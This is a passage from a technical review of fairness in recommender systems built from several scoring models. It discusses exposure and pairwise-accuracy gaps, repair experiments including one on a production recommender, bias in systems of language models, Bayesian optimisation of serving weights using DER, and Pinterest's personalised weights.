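Each score alone still puts one book from each group in the top two places, but the sum of the scores puts both white authors' books there. If the serving weights make one score count more than 1.25 times as much as the other, each group again has one book in the top two.

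### Accuracy between groups

Wang and colleagues' second measure, the pairwise accuracy gap, takes account of what users want to read, unlike exposure. It uses pairs of items from different groups where the user clicked one item and ignored the other. Group A's accuracy is how often its clicked items rank above group B's ignored ones, and group B's accuracy is defined the same way with the groups swapped. The gap is the difference between the two accuracies. Each accuracy resembles an AUC, but it compares items across groups instead of within one.

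In the counterexample for this measure, each group has two clicked items and two ignored ones. The scores are on an arbitrary scale.

| Items | First score | Second score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked, group A | 1 and 4 | 4 and 1 | 4 and 4 |
| Clicked, group B | 1 and 4 | 1 and 4 | 1 and 16 |
| Ignored, either group | 2 and 3 | 3 and 2 | 6 and 6 |

On either score alone, a clicked item with a score of 4 ranks above both ignored items and one with a score of 1 ranks below both, so accuracy is 0.5 for each group. After multiplication, group A's clicked items rank below both ignored items, and its accuracy falls to 0. Group B's accuracy stays at 0.5, so the gap is 0.5. Adding the scores produces the same gap if the ignored items score 3.5 instead of 3.

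The clicked items in groups A and B have the same set of scores from the first model and the same set from the second, but the scores are paired differently. In group A, each item scores high on one model and low on the other. In group B, one item scores high on both models and the other scores low on both. Testing each model separately cannot detect this difference.

### When fairness carries over

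Wang and colleagues also look for conditions under which fair components make a fair system. Their Theorem 1 covers the case where exposure depends only on whether an item is in the top or bottom half of the list. It assumes that, in each group, the logarithm of each score and the sum of the two logarithms are symmetrically distributed. Under these assumptions, if the two groups have the same median on each component, they also have the same median on the product.

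The proof uses the fact that the median of a symmetric distribution equals its mean. The mean of a sum is always the sum of the means, so under these assumptions the same is true of medians. If two groups of equal size have the same median total, half of each group is in the top half of the list. The same argument works for a weighted sum if the scores themselves are symmetrically distributed.

The book examples are consistent with the theorem because the median scores differ between the two groups of authors. On the logarithmic scale, the median click score corresponds to 0.20 for non-white authors and about 0.24 for white authors. In the second example, where the shop adds the scores, the medians are 0.25 and 0.275. Equal medians are therefore a stricter test than equal exposure, and an auditor who compared medians would have noticed a difference in both examples.

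However, two groups with equal median scores can still be treated unequally at the top of the list. Suppose group A's two items have component scores of (0.1, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.1), and group B's have (0.1, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.4). Both groups have the same set of scores on each component. The sums are 0.5 and 0.5 for group A and 0.2 and 0.8 for group B, so the medians are equal and each group has one item in the top half. But group B always has the top item, so a site that shows only one item would give group A no exposure.

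Theorem 2 concerns pairwise accuracy. For a clicked item i and an ignored item j, the difference between their products is

f_0(i) · [f_1(i) − f_1(j)] + f_1(j) · [f_0(i) − f_0(j)]

With positive scores, each part is positive exactly when the corresponding model ranks the clicked item higher, so the chance that a part is positive is that model's accuracy. The theorem requires the chance of a positive total to equal the sum of the two accuracies. As printed, this condition is too strong to be useful, because if both models do better than a coin toss, their accuracies add up to more than 1, which no probability can equal.

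If two models order every pair of items the same way, their product and any positively weighted sum also order it that way. The combined ranking then has the same accuracy for each group as the components, so if the components' accuracy is equal between groups, the combined accuracy is too. Wang and colleagues give this agreement in sign as one case in which their condition holds, but it does not hold there, because two models that both rank the same 70% of pairs correctly would need a total of 140%.

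Full agreement is a strong requirement, because a second model that never disagreed with the first would not change the order of any of these pairs. Wang and colleagues explain that ranking by clicks alone rewards clickbait, which is why a platform wants a second model. Partial agreement may be enough in practice. In their experiments, including one on a production recommender, correcting the unfairness in every component closed most of the system's fairness gap.

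### Patterns of scores and preferences of users

These papers also differ from *From Models to Systems* in what makes an item good overall. Hsu and colleagues point out that multiplying scores favors items that are good in every respect, while taking the maximum favors items that are good in any one respect. Their own weighted sum lies between the two. They attribute the maximum to Atwood, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Towards A Scalable Solution for Improving Multi-Group Fairness in Compositional Classification*.

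If all users valued every outcome alike, a man and a woman with the same covariates would get equal utility, but the white authors' books would still take the top two places. If both groups of authors had the same combinations of scores, neither would have an advantage in exposure, but the man and the woman could still get unequal utility from what the site showed them. Combinations of scores can also hurt viewers, as they did the rural job seekers in the calibration example. An auditor can find the unfair ranking of items in the final ranking because it results from these combinations, but the gap between viewers with identical covariates comes from their preferences, which an auditor cannot see in the ranking.

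## Experiments: does repairing every component repair the system?

Counterexamples prove that fair components can form an unfair ranking, but not that real components usually do. Wang and colleagues looked for the effect in artificial data, bank records and a large production recommender.

### Testing a repair before building it

Retraining a large model to be fairer is expensive, and the effort is wasted if the other components undo the improvement. Counterfactual testing estimates the result in advance. An engineer takes one component's logged scores, replaces them with the scores a repaired version might have given, and recalculates the fairness gap of the whole system. If the system multiplies its scores, the new total for item x is

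f(x) · g_k(x) / f_k(x)

where f is the old total, f_k is the component's old score and g_k is its repaired score. For a weighted sum, the engineer would add α_k(g_k − f_k) to the old total instead.

The simplest repair, distribution matching, sorts each group's items by score and gives group B's highest-scoring item the score of group A's highest-scoring item, and so on down the list. If group A's click scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and group B's are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, group B's items receive 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Another version, designed for pairwise accuracy, matches the score differences between clicked and ignored items. A lighter repair, normalisation, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

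All of these repairs use each item's group, which a live system often lacks. Matching the score differences also uses the clicks, which no system has when it ranks the items. The repairs therefore simulate what better training might achieve.

Wang and colleagues warn that repairing only one component can make a system less fair. If two components are biased in opposite directions, their biases may cancel out until someone repairs one of them. Engineers therefore need to test combinations of repairs as well as single ones.

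### Artificial scores

The first tests used two components and 1,000 artificial items in each of two groups. Group A's scores averaged 10 on the first component and 5 on the second, and group B's averaged 9 and 4. The two scores were independent in one dataset, but in the other they were anti-correlated for group B, so its items with a high score on one component tended to have a low score on the other. The table shows the exposure gap, which is negative where group B received more exposure.

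| Components repaired | Independent, matching | Anti-correlated, matching | Independent, normalisation | Anti-correlated, normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| First only | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Second only | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Both | −0.04 | 0.25 | −0.03 | 0.39 |

With independent scores, matching both components nearly closes the gap, while matching only one closes much less of it. With average scores, the product is 10 × 5 = 50 for group A and 9 × 4 = 36 for group B. Matching the first component raises group B's product to 40, matching the second raises it to 45, and matching both raises it to 50.

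With anti-correlated scores, matching both components still leaves a gap of 0.25, again because of how the scores are paired. Few of group B's items score high on both components, so its score products cluster in the middle of the ranking and group A's items fill most of the top places.

This gap can arise even when the two groups' median products are equal, because exposure falls with every position. After matching, the medians are almost equal, as Theorem 1 predicts. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to a failure of the symmetry that their theorem requires, but that cannot be the main reason. The sum of group B's two scores is symmetric by construction, and the sum of their logarithms, which the theorem uses, is very nearly symmetric.

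Normalising both components of the anti-correlated data leaves a larger gap than normalising either one alone. Normalisation makes every below-average score negative. The serving layer multiplies the two scores, so an item that is below average on both gets a positive product and can rank near the top. About half of group A's items have two scores of the same sign, compared with about a quarter of group B's, so group A gets most of the high combined scores. Adding the normalised scores instead of multiplying them would avoid this defect.

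### Bank records

The next test used the German Credit dataset, which describes 690 male and 310 female bank customers. Wang and colleagues ranked them by the product of credit amount, age, number of existing loans at the bank and number of dependants. Treating the groups as equal in size, they found an exposure gap of 0.22 in favour of men.

Matching one attribute reduced the gap to between 0.17 and 0.20. Matching age and amount of credit reduced it to 0.13, adding the number of dependants reduced it to 0.08, and matching all four attributes reduced it to 0.07. Normalisation also narrowed the gap when the groups' real sizes were taken into account.

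The components in this test are facts about customers rather than predictions by trained models, and the test ranks people by multiplying their age by their number of dependants, which no bank would do. It therefore shows only that composition can work with the uneven data found in real records.

### A production recommender

The strongest evidence comes from a large recommender that multiplied three scores, one for the chance of a click and two for different signs of user satisfaction. Wang and colleagues measured the gap in pairwise accuracy between two groups of items, but they do not name the groups or the product.

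The table shows the result of matching the score differences offline. The last column comes from a later experiment, in which the team retrained the models.

| Components repaired | Accuracy, group A | Accuracy, group B | Gap, offline test | Gap after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.586 | 0.741 | 0.155 | not reported |
| Clicks only | 0.647 | 0.741 | 0.094 | 0.080 |
| First satisfaction score only | 0.667 | 0.741 | 0.074 | 0.088 |
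| Second satisfaction score only | 0.620 | 0.741 | 0.121 | 0.067 |
| All three | 0.763 | 0.741 | 0.022 | 0.013 |

Repairing all three components removes about 86% of the system's gap in the offline test. Repairing only one removes between a fifth and a half of it, and a component's own gap poorly predicts how much repairing it will help. The click score and the second satisfaction score had similar gaps, 0.102 and 0.108, but repairing the click score reduced the system's gap about twice as much.

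Wang and colleagues also tried matching all of each group's scores, and matching the scores of clicked and ignored items separately. Across the three methods, repairing one component left a gap of 0.074 to 0.126, and repairing all three left 0.022 to 0.024. The final gaps were nearly identical, but accuracy differed widely. Matching the score differences raised group A's accuracy to 0.763 and left group B's unchanged. The other two methods raised group A's accuracy to only 0.67 or 0.68 and cut group B's from 0.741 to about 0.65. Much of the reduction in the gap under these two methods therefore came from ranking group B's items less accurately.

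For the retraining, the researchers added a fairness penalty to each model's usual training objective. The penalty grows as the score differences between clicked and ignored items diverge between the two groups. Each model's penalty could be applied without considering the other models, which matters on a platform where separate teams build them. Applying the penalty to all three models left a gap of 0.013.

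Retraining confirmed that repairing every component works much better than repairing one, but it did not confirm which to repair first. In the offline test, the first satisfaction score was the best single component to repair and the second satisfaction score was the worst. After retraining, the order was exactly reversed. The data had changed slightly between the two experiments, and Wang and colleagues give no margins of error, so the reversal may be chance. Even so, it is a reason to be cautious about using counterfactual tests to decide which model to repair first, which is one of the uses they propose. They also report only gaps for the retrained models, so any loss of accuracy is unknown.

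### Why composition worked

Wang and colleagues found that most of the production system's scores were correlated, and they say this is why fairness carried over from the individual models to the whole system. If an item with a high click score usually has high satisfaction scores too, the groups can't differ much in how their scores are paired.

Matching each component's score distribution across the two groups repairs the system if the scores also depend on each other in the same way in both groups. Both groups then have the same combinations of scores equally often, and therefore the same distribution of final scores, whether the system adds the scores or multiplies them. The scores don't have to be correlated, since matching also worked on the independent artificial scores. In the anti-correlated dataset, the scores were related in one group and unrelated in the other. An engineer can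 check for this problem before any repair by comparing the correlations between scores in each group.

The results come from one recommender as it was in 2021 or earlier. A platform that has since changed its models or its formula would need to test again, because the new scores may be related differently.

### Why this does not close the utility gap

The production result is consistent with the argument that fair models can leave users with unequal utility, because the pairwise accuracy gap compares groups of items, not groups of users. The metric counts a click as proof that an item deserved a high rank, and does not record who clicked or how much the click was worth to that person. Hsu and colleagues criticise earlier work on composition for treating all outcomes as equally important, which does not account for groups of users who value them differently.

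Counterfactual testing would not help in the two-job example from the theory. Both scoring models are already exact, so there is nothing to repair and the utility gap stays at 0.30.

To adapt the method to viewers, a platform could replace the scores, find the item each user would then see, and calculate each group's average utility. It would need to know each group's true preferences and how users would respond to items they had never seen. Research on item-side measures does not remove this requirement. According to Rampisela, nobody knows whether improving a fairness measure that covers several parties would automatically improve the measures for each party.

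### Many groups and many classifiers

Repairing every component becomes harder as the number of components grows. Atwood and colleagues examine filters that remove content if any one of several classifiers flags it. They want acceptable content from every group to have the same chance of wrongful removal. The obvious method adds one training penalty for each combination of classifier and group. With 100 classifiers and two groups, that makes 200 penalties, each of which needs its own labelled examples at every training step.

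The method reduces this burden in two ways. At each step, it picks one group at random and applies the penalty only to that group. It also uses the same examples for all classifiers, limited to those that none of them should flag. The second change fits the system's purpose, because wrongly calling a comment toxic does no extra harm if the filter should remove it as an insult anyway.

If each classifier has the same error rate for both groups, and no two classifiers ever flag the same item, then the whole filter also has the same error rate for both groups, because its error rate is the sum of theirs. When classifiers flag some of the same items, the filter's error rates can differ between groups. Suppose two classifiers each wrongly flag 10% of acceptable comments in both groups. If they flag the same comments in one group and different comments in the other, the filter removes 10% of the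 first group's acceptable comments and 20% of the second's.

Atwood and colleagues tested the method on Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments, with classifiers for toxicity, insults and attacks on identity. For each of four groups, repairing the three classifiers gave better accuracy at a given level of fairness than training and repairing a single classifier for the final decision. This favours work on components, but some of the advantage could come from training the three classifiers on why a comment was unacceptable, when the single classifier was trained only on whether it was.

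Atwood and colleagues also tested a production filter that enforces a product's content rules. Such a system may have between 10 and 1,000 of these rules. The method with one penalty per combination was too slow to run. The faster method ran at 86% of the normal training speed and kept 96% of the original score on a standard measure of accuracy. The ratio of the minority's wrongful-removal rate to that of the comparison group fell to 65% of its original value for one minority and 83% for the other. They do not publish the original ratios, so how unequal the rates remained is unknown. If the first ratio started at 1.5, the rates ended nearly equal, but if it started at 3, the minority's rate was still almost twice the comparison group's.

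The method needs plenty of examples that break no rule, and it does not address people who belong to two disadvantaged groups at once.

### Later tests with language models

Live tests of fairness in recommenders are still rare, as Rampisela observed in 2026. Several recent experiments instead examine systems built from language models, whose components influence each other more freely than scores in a formula do.

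In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (2025), Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues had groups of three language models discuss a person's record and agree on a prediction, such as whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers measured bias as the difference between the accuracy for men and for women. Three models with individual gaps of 0.108 to 0.115 had a gap of 0.133 or 0.136 as a group, depending on the discussion format. Another three, with individual gaps of 0.095 to 0.109, had smaller group gaps of 0.092 and 0.077.

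Across 20 such systems, discussion reduced the accuracy gap by a median of 3% on the income data and 8% on German Credit. In the worst 5% of comparisons, however, it increased the gap by at least 38% and 45%, respectively. Some of this variation is probably noise. The income test covered only 488 people, and in a sample that small, chance alone can move a gap between men and women by about three percentage points. Madigan and colleagues sensibly conclude that developers must test the whole system, but their models were all biased to begin with, so the experiment does not show what happens when every component is fair.

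In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) deliberately biased models by prompting them to favour one group. When they did this to every model in a system, the total bias could exceed the sum of the individual biases. An engineer therefore cannot always predict a system's bias by measuring each model's bias and adding up the results.

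*Mitigating Bias in RAG* (Kim, Springer and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest later evidence on repairing a single component. It studies retrieval-augmented generation, in which a retriever finds a document and a language model reads it before answering. The test questions, such as one asking for a famous athlete, have both male and female correct answers. The scale runs from −1, where every answer names a man, to 1, where every answer names a woman.

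Negative scores here indicate a bias towards men, and positive scores a bias towards women. Meta's Llama model with 405 billion parameters scored −0.57 on its own, the retriever scored −0.25, and the two together scored −0.64. Kim and colleagues then trained retrievers with many levels of bias and found that the system's score rose linearly with the retriever's. The system's score reached zero when the retriever favoured documents about women, with a score of 0.32. With a neutral retriever, the answers would still have been skewed towards men.

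This agrees with the warning from Wang and colleagues that repairing one component can fail when another stays biased, but it does not count against repairing them all. Kim and colleagues fit a formula to their results in which the system's bias is the sum of the language model's bias, a multiple of the retriever's bias, and a remainder for other influences, such as document quality. If both components were neutral, only the remainder would be left. Kim and colleagues did not test that case, because they changed the retriever but not the language models.

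## Simulation: fair models, imposed differences in preference

Repairing the scoring models cannot close a gap that comes from users' preferences, so Hsu and colleagues try to reduce it by tuning the shared serving weights. Testing this realistically requires data on several outcomes for each item. They found no public benchmark that credibly represented an industrial system in this respect, so they adapted four datasets and assigned preferences to the users.

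### Four datasets with fair models

Three of the datasets start from real ratings: films on MovieLens, clothes from the retailer ModCloth, and electronics bought online. The fourth is synthetic and consists of two prediction problems that a standard software package generated independently. Every dataset has two outcomes and two groups, with 80% of users in one group and 20% in the other. The table shows the AUC of each scoring model.

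| Dataset | First outcome, larger group | First outcome, smaller group | Second outcome, larger group | Second outcome, smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| MovieLens | 0.780 | 0.790 | 0.927 | 0.934 |
| ModCloth | 0.830 | 0.826 | 0.854 | 0.872 |
| Electronics | 0.857 | 0.865 | 0.829 | 0.830 |

The largest AUC difference between the groups is 0.018, for ModCloth's second outcome, and it favours the smaller group. An auditor who compared AUCs would probably pass all eight models, but that comparison does not cover calibration.

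For each simulated visit, the program draws a user, fetches 20 items and shows her the one with the highest weighted total. It then uses her group's preferences and the outcomes recorded for that item to calculate her utility.

### Changes to the data

MovieLens contains ratings only for films that people watched, so Hsu and colleagues added random films as unwatched ones. The first outcome is whether a user watched a film, and the second is whether she liked it, meaning a rating of 3 or more. If people could like only films they had watched, the two outcomes would be so closely tied that a trivial choice of weights might be the best one. The team therefore trained a model on the watched films and used it to predict whether each user would have liked the unwatched ones.

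They also scrambled the gender labels. Their theory assumes that men and women with the same covariates respond alike, and scrambling removes any real difference in response. It also gives both groups the same mix of viewing histories, apart from chance, so the outer terms of the three-term split vanish and the whole utility gap comes from preferences. The groups' AUCs on MovieLens match closely, as expected, because both groups are random samples of the same users. The same applies to the synthetic data, where they assigned groups at random.

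For ModCloth and Electronics, they added items that users had not bought and sampled ratings for them. The two outcomes were positively correlated in both datasets, possibly because of how the team had added these items. They reversed one outcome in each dataset, "viewed" in ModCloth and "rating" in Electronics, along with its predictions. Reversing both leaves the AUC unchanged but changes what utility means, so that a ModCloth user gains when the site shows her something she did not view, and an Electronics user gains from a product she rated poorly.

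Hsu and colleagues defend the reversal by arguing that a platform is unlikely to run several models that capture the same signal. But in the production recommender that Wang and colleagues studied at Google, most of the scores were correlated. The reversal matters because serving weights have little effect if the same item is best on every outcome. Suppose job A in the two-job example had a 40% chance of an application as well as its 60% chance of a click. It would beat job B on both outcomes, so any positive weights would select it, and changing them could not reduce the remaining gap of 0.12 between the groups.

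The last step was to give the two groups different preferences, which none of the four datasets records. The difference is therefore an assumption in all of them, although the abstract of the published version describes tests on "synthetic and real datasets". When the groups respond alike but have different preferences, the identity implies unequal utility for users with the same X, unless the differences cancel out. The gap therefore follows from the assumptions, and the simulation tests whether a search over shared weights can narrow it.

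### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation is a way to choose which weights a platform should try next when each test is slow and noisy. Frazier (2018) writes in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* that it works best with fewer than 20 numbers to set and suits problems where each measurement takes so much time or money that only a few hundred are possible.

The analyst first measures the results at a few settings, then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a predicted result and a range of uncertainty for every setting, including untried ones. The model is based on the assumption that similar settings produce similar results, so its predictions are more certain near past measurements. A formula called the acquisition function uses the prediction and the uncertainty to rate how useful each setting would be to try next. The analyst tries the setting with the highest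 rating, adds the result to the data, refits the model and repeats until the budget runs out.

The assumption that similar weights give similar results fails for a single visit. In the two-job example, the site switches abruptly from job B to job A when the click weight passes 0.4. The assumption is more reasonable for a whole site, because different visits switch at different weights, so the average result changes gradually.

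The most common acquisition function is expected improvement. If U* is the best average utility so far and U(α) is the unknown utility at weights α, it is

EI(α) = E[ max(U(α) − U*, 0) ]

A setting that turns out worse than the current best counts as zero, because the platform can keep the weights it already has. If the model's prediction has mean m and standard deviation s, this equals

(m − U*) · Φ(z) + s · φ(z), with z = (m − U*) / s

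where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ is its density.

Suppose the best average so far is 0.44. One untried setting has a predicted utility of 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and another has 0.42 with a standard deviation of 0.06. Their expected improvements are 0.011 and 0.015. The method tries the second setting, although its predicted utility is lower, because it has a better chance of a large gain.

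Hsu and colleagues test two versions, the first of which applies expected improvement to average utility. Because the larger group makes up 80% of users, this search will tend towards weights that suit that group.

### Measuring equality with DER

The second version also measures how equal the groups are. For this it uses DER, which Friedberg, Ambler and Saint-Jacques (2022), in *Representation-Aware Experimentation*, developed at LinkedIn for analysing experiments. For k groups with average outcomes μ_1 to μ_k, the version in *From Models to Systems* is

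DER = 1 − k/(k − 1) · Σ_i ( μ_i / Σ_j μ_j − 1/k )²

With two groups, this simplifies to

DER = 1 − ( (μ_1 − μ_0) / (μ_1 + μ_0) )²

When everyone sees job A in the two-job example, the two groups' average utilities are 0.50 and 0.20. The difference is 0.30 and the sum is 0.70, so DER is 1 − (0.30/0.70)², or 0.82. When everyone sees job B, both groups average 0.30, so DER is 1.

The original measure does not subtract the sum from 1, so 0 means equality and 1 means that one group has everything. Hsu and colleagues reversed the scale so that higher values are better, as they explain in a footnote. However, they still write that DER is 0 when all the averages are equal. This is true of the original measure, but their formula gives 1.

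Because DER squares the differences, small ones barely lower it. If one group gets 10% less than the other, DER is still 0.997. DER also does not account for the overall level, so a search that maximised DER alone could choose weights that serve everyone badly.

Friedberg and colleagues designed DER to flag experiments that deserve a closer look. They warn that equal representation is not the same as fairness, partly because groups may have different preferences. Hsu and colleagues use DER as a target in a setting where preferences differ by design. In the two-job example, giving each group its best job produces a DER of only 0.94, so maximizing DER would mean showing everyone job B instead.

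DER is also hard to measure precisely when one group is small. Suppose a round covers 1,000 visits, 200 of them by group 0, and everyone sees job A. If clicks and applications are independent, DER is 0.82, and Friedberg and colleagues' formula for sampling error gives a margin of error of about 0.07. The 200 visits by group 0 account for about nine tenths of the variance.

### Searching for utility and equality together

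A standard way to include fairness in Bayesian optimisation is to set a minimum level for it and multiply each setting's expected improvement by the probability that the setting meets that minimum. Hsu and colleagues reject this method because the multiplication is valid only if utility and fairness are independent, and DER is calculated from the same utilities as the average. They also see no obvious minimum to choose for DER.

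They use expected hypervolume improvement (EHVI) instead, which treats average utility and DER as separate goals. Each setting is a point with average utility on the horizontal axis and DER on the vertical. If group 1 makes up 80% of users, showing job A to everyone gives the point (0.44, 0.82), and showing job B to everyone gives (0.30, 1). The first setting has higher utility but lower DER, so neither beats the other. The settings that no other setting beats form the Pareto frontier.

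The hypervolume measures how good a frontier is. With two goals, it is the area of all points that some setting on the frontier equals or beats on both goals, measured from a corner the analyst chooses. With that corner at zero on both axes, the two settings above cover an area of 0.44 × 0.82 + 0.30 × 0.18, or about 0.41.

Suppose that, on a site with more postings, a new setting gave an average utility of 0.40 and a DER of 0.95. It would add a rectangle of area 0.013, spanning utilities from 0.30 to 0.40 and DERs from 0.82 to 0.95. A setting with a utility of 0.29 and a DER of 0.99 would add no area, because showing job B to everyone is better on both measures.

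The utility and DER of an untried setting are unknown, so the search uses the expected increase in area. *Differentiable Expected Hypervolume Improvement for Parallel Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Daulton, Balandat and Bakshy, 2020) gives an efficient way to estimate this expected increase. The method draws many possible results from the Gaussian process, calculates the added area for each and averages them. It can also rate a batch of settings together.

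In Fair EHVI, Hsu and colleagues' version, each round produces ten candidate settings, and the program tries the one with the highest expected gain in DER. They also considered choosing by expected gain in utility or at random, but found that choosing by DER worked best. This rule tilts the search towards equality more than the area alone would. If the team compared the rules on the same four datasets, the final results may look somewhat better than they would on new data.

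Fair EHVI uses group membership to calculate DER but not to choose what anyone sees. It therefore avoids open disparate treatment but still has the limits of shared weights.

### Results

Hsu and colleagues ran 20 trials of 20 rounds on each dataset. In each round, the program chose a pair of weights, simulated a batch of visits and recorded average utility and DER. They compared Fair EHVI with expected improvement on utility alone and with random search, which draws new weights at random every round.

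Fair EHVI had a better average DER than both alternatives on all four datasets, and the differences were statistically significant. It also supplied the most points on the combined Pareto frontier of utility and DER. On Electronics, its average utility was slightly lower than random search's. Plain expected improvement also did worse than random search there, even though it optimizes only utility.

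The datasets differ in how utility and DER depend on the two weights.

| Dataset | Shape of the trade-off |
|---|---|
| Synthetic | The best compromises lie where the two weights are equal |
| MovieLens | Measured utility is very noisy, so the best region is hard to locate |
| ModCloth | The best utility and the best DER lie in opposite corners |
| Electronics | Utility and DER are nearly flat, so almost any weights do fairly well |

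In the synthetic data, every pair of equal weights amounts to the same setting, so a platform can serve both average utility and equality with one choice. On ModCloth, the weights that are best for average utility put most of the emphasis on one outcome, and those that are best for equality put it on the other. A platform must therefore trade one goal against the other, and Fair EHVI can only show it the available compromises. On Electronics, any search had little room to improve the results, which explains why random weights did so well.

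These results show that a search that measures DER can find more equal weights, often without losing utility. However, the comparison is not very demanding, because neither alternative takes DER into account and the only method that does would be expected to improve it. The experiment also omits the version with a minimum fairness level that Hsu and colleagues argue against, and the simple alternative of trying 20 random settings and keeping the best compromise.

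Random search could be a strong alternative here because, with two outcomes, there is only one ratio to find. If random draws are spread evenly over its range, the chance that at least one of 20 falls in the best tenth is 88%. But the comparison averages over all the rounds, and random search keeps drawing poor settings to the end, so a method that returns to good settings has an advantage even if both find equally good ones. With ten outcomes there would be nine ratios to set, and random draws would seldom be close to the best values for all of them. Bayesian optimisation could have a larger advantage there, but the simulation does not test this.

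### From simulated feedback to live users

Noise in the simulation is also a problem because EHVI assumes exact measurements, as Daulton, Balandat and Bakshy (2021) explain in *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement*. A setting that looks good only because of a lucky round stays on the measured frontier, and later rounds go toward beating its inflated result. In their illustration, the search ended up with a cluster of similar settings instead of a good range of trade-offs. They propose a version of EHVI that averages over the possible positions of the true frontier, and it was much more robust to noise in their tests.

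Hsu and colleagues used the version for exact measurements, although their measurements are noisy because each round draws a new sample of users. The version for noisy measurements might have improved their results, especially on MovieLens. Settings with lucky measurements are also the most likely to appear on their frontiers, which inflates the results of all the methods. This casts less doubt on the ranking of the methods than on the levels they reach.

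Live tests would take much longer than simulated ones. Daulton and colleagues note that a company may need several weeks to test a single configuration. At two weeks per round, 20 consecutive rounds would take 40 weeks, during which the scoring models and the users might change. Testing several settings at once would shorten the search but leave fewer users for each, making the smaller group's results even less certain.

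The simulated search also receives better information than a platform would. It does not receive the groups' preferences, but in each round it receives the utilities they produce. For live use, Hsu and colleagues suggest calculating DER from counts such as sessions or confirmed hires per group, but equalising those counts might not equalise utility.

The researchers chose each group's preferences, so the experiment cannot show how much real groups differ in what they value. If the chosen preferences had been more similar, the gaps would have been smaller. If they had been identical, the gaps on MovieLens and the synthetic data would have been close to zero. The experiment also does not measure the other causes of inequality in the theory, because every test starts with models that are about equally accurate for both groups, and none varies the quality of candidate retrieval between groups.

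### Later work on tuning weights

Later research seems to have made little direct use of these experiments. *Reproducing FACTER* (2026) cites the paper but reproduces a different fairness method, which repairs language model prompts. Research on tuning weights automatically has continued separately, and some of it addresses practical problems that the simulation leaves out.

*ACT* (2025) describes a system that regularly recalculates a recommender's weights, for example every day, as models and users change. It tries a grid of weights offline and keeps only those that meet limits on the platform's metrics. A platform could add a minimum DER to these limits, but it would have to choose that minimum, and the difficulty of doing so led Hsu and colleagues to EHVI.

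*AgenticRecTune* (2026) reports on AI agents that propose settings for several stages of a production recommender, including the weights on its scores, and test them on live users. In the first of these stages, the agents focus their tests on the weights that affect results most. This would save effort in a case like Electronics, where changing the weights has little effect on results.

*From Models to Systems* searches for one set of weights for everyone. *Uncertain Multi-Objective Recommendation via Orthogonal Meta-Learning Enhanced Bayesian Optimization* (2025) instead clusters users by statistical features and uses Bayesian optimisation to find separate weights for each cluster. These weights balance training objectives rather than scores in a serving layer. According to the paper, a separate search for every user is impractical because there are too many users. Clustering would be another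 way to personalise serving weights on covariates, like the earlier example of separate weights for construction workers and nurses.

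## Field experiments: replacing shared weights with personalised ones

Hsu and colleagues decided what each group valued in the simulations. A platform can avoid making that assumption by running a live test, in which it randomly assigns real users to the usual shared weights or to personalised ones and compares what they do. Pinterest and Kuaishou have both published such tests since 2025. None of the tests was designed to study fairness between groups, but they give some idea of how much users lose when they all share a single set of weights.

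The most informative field experiment is a 2026 study by the Pinterest team that described weeks to months of tuning weights by hand. It concerns the home feed, a stream of images called pins, which users can save or open to see related pins. According to the team, production weights are typically global, so they impose the same trade-off on users with different intents.

### How Pinterest chooses weights for each request

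The scores for saves and for views of related pins make up almost 90% of a pin's total score on the home feed. Their production weights are 91.6 and 9.1, so a save counts about as much as ten views. The team picked seven candidate values for each weight, between 10 and 200 for saves and between 1 and 30 for views, giving 49 pairs. The new system chooses one pair each time a user requests pins. The scoring models and the other weights stay the same.

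To collect training data, Pinterest applied a random pair to 1.25% of requests. It recorded whether the user saved any of the top pins and whether they viewed any related pins. A neural network trained on 14 days of these records predicts the probability of each outcome for every pair, using the user's profile, past actions and the context of the visit. The network needs no information about the pins, so it can run alongside the scoring models without slowing the page.

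A single number between 0 and 1, here called λ, sets the balance between the two goals. The system chooses the pair of weights with the highest value of

λ · (chance of a view) + (1 − λ) · (chance of a save)

Suppose that, for one request, pair A gives a 40% chance of a view and a 10% chance of a save, and pair B gives 55% and 8%. If λ is 0.2, pair A scores 0.160 and pair B 0.174, so the system uses B. If λ is 0.1, the scores are 0.130 and 0.127, so it uses A. The platform can therefore change the balance between views and saves by adjusting λ, without retraining anything.

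Pinterest had already tried personalised weights in advertising. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning* (2025) describes a system that learns to choose the weights for an ad request directly from serving logs. It does not predict the value of each choice, because immediate rewards vary too much to predict well. The home-feed system does make such predictions, so the team could compare different values of λ before any live test.

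The team compared 25 values on a further seven days of randomly weighted traffic. For each value, it looked only at requests where the random pair of weights matched the system's choice, about one in 49, and averaged what users did. It then tested a few promising values live for two weeks, giving each version 1% of home-feed traffic.

### Personalised weights against static weights with the same averages

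A personalised system may do better simply because its weights are better on average. To separate this from the effect of personalisation, the team also tested static weights set to the personalised system's averages. The average weight on views, for example, was 11.83 instead of 9.1. The table shows changes relative to the production weights. A successful session is one with at least one important positive action.

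| | Saves | Related-pin views | Successful sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static weights with the same averages | −0.24% | +0.07% | +0.02% |
| Personalised weights | +0.12% | +0.21% | +0.11% |

The static version did not reproduce the gains, so the team attributes them to choosing weights by context. The effects are small, and the paper gives no margins of error. In the abstract, the team describes a 0.13% rise in successful sessions in another live test as significant, but in the discussion it treats a 0.09% fall as no decline. The 0.11% rise in the table is between these two in size.

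Another of the team's tests gives a rough idea of the noise. Three of its versions used the same λ for Pinterest's most active users, so those users got the same treatment in all three. Their saves still changed by −0.09%, +0.36% and −0.11%, a spread of 0.47 percentage points. The two rows of the table differ by only 0.36 points in saves, which could be chance. Successful sessions varied by only 0.05 points across the same three versions, so the table's 0.09-point difference in sessions is more credible. But three versions are too few for a firm estimate.

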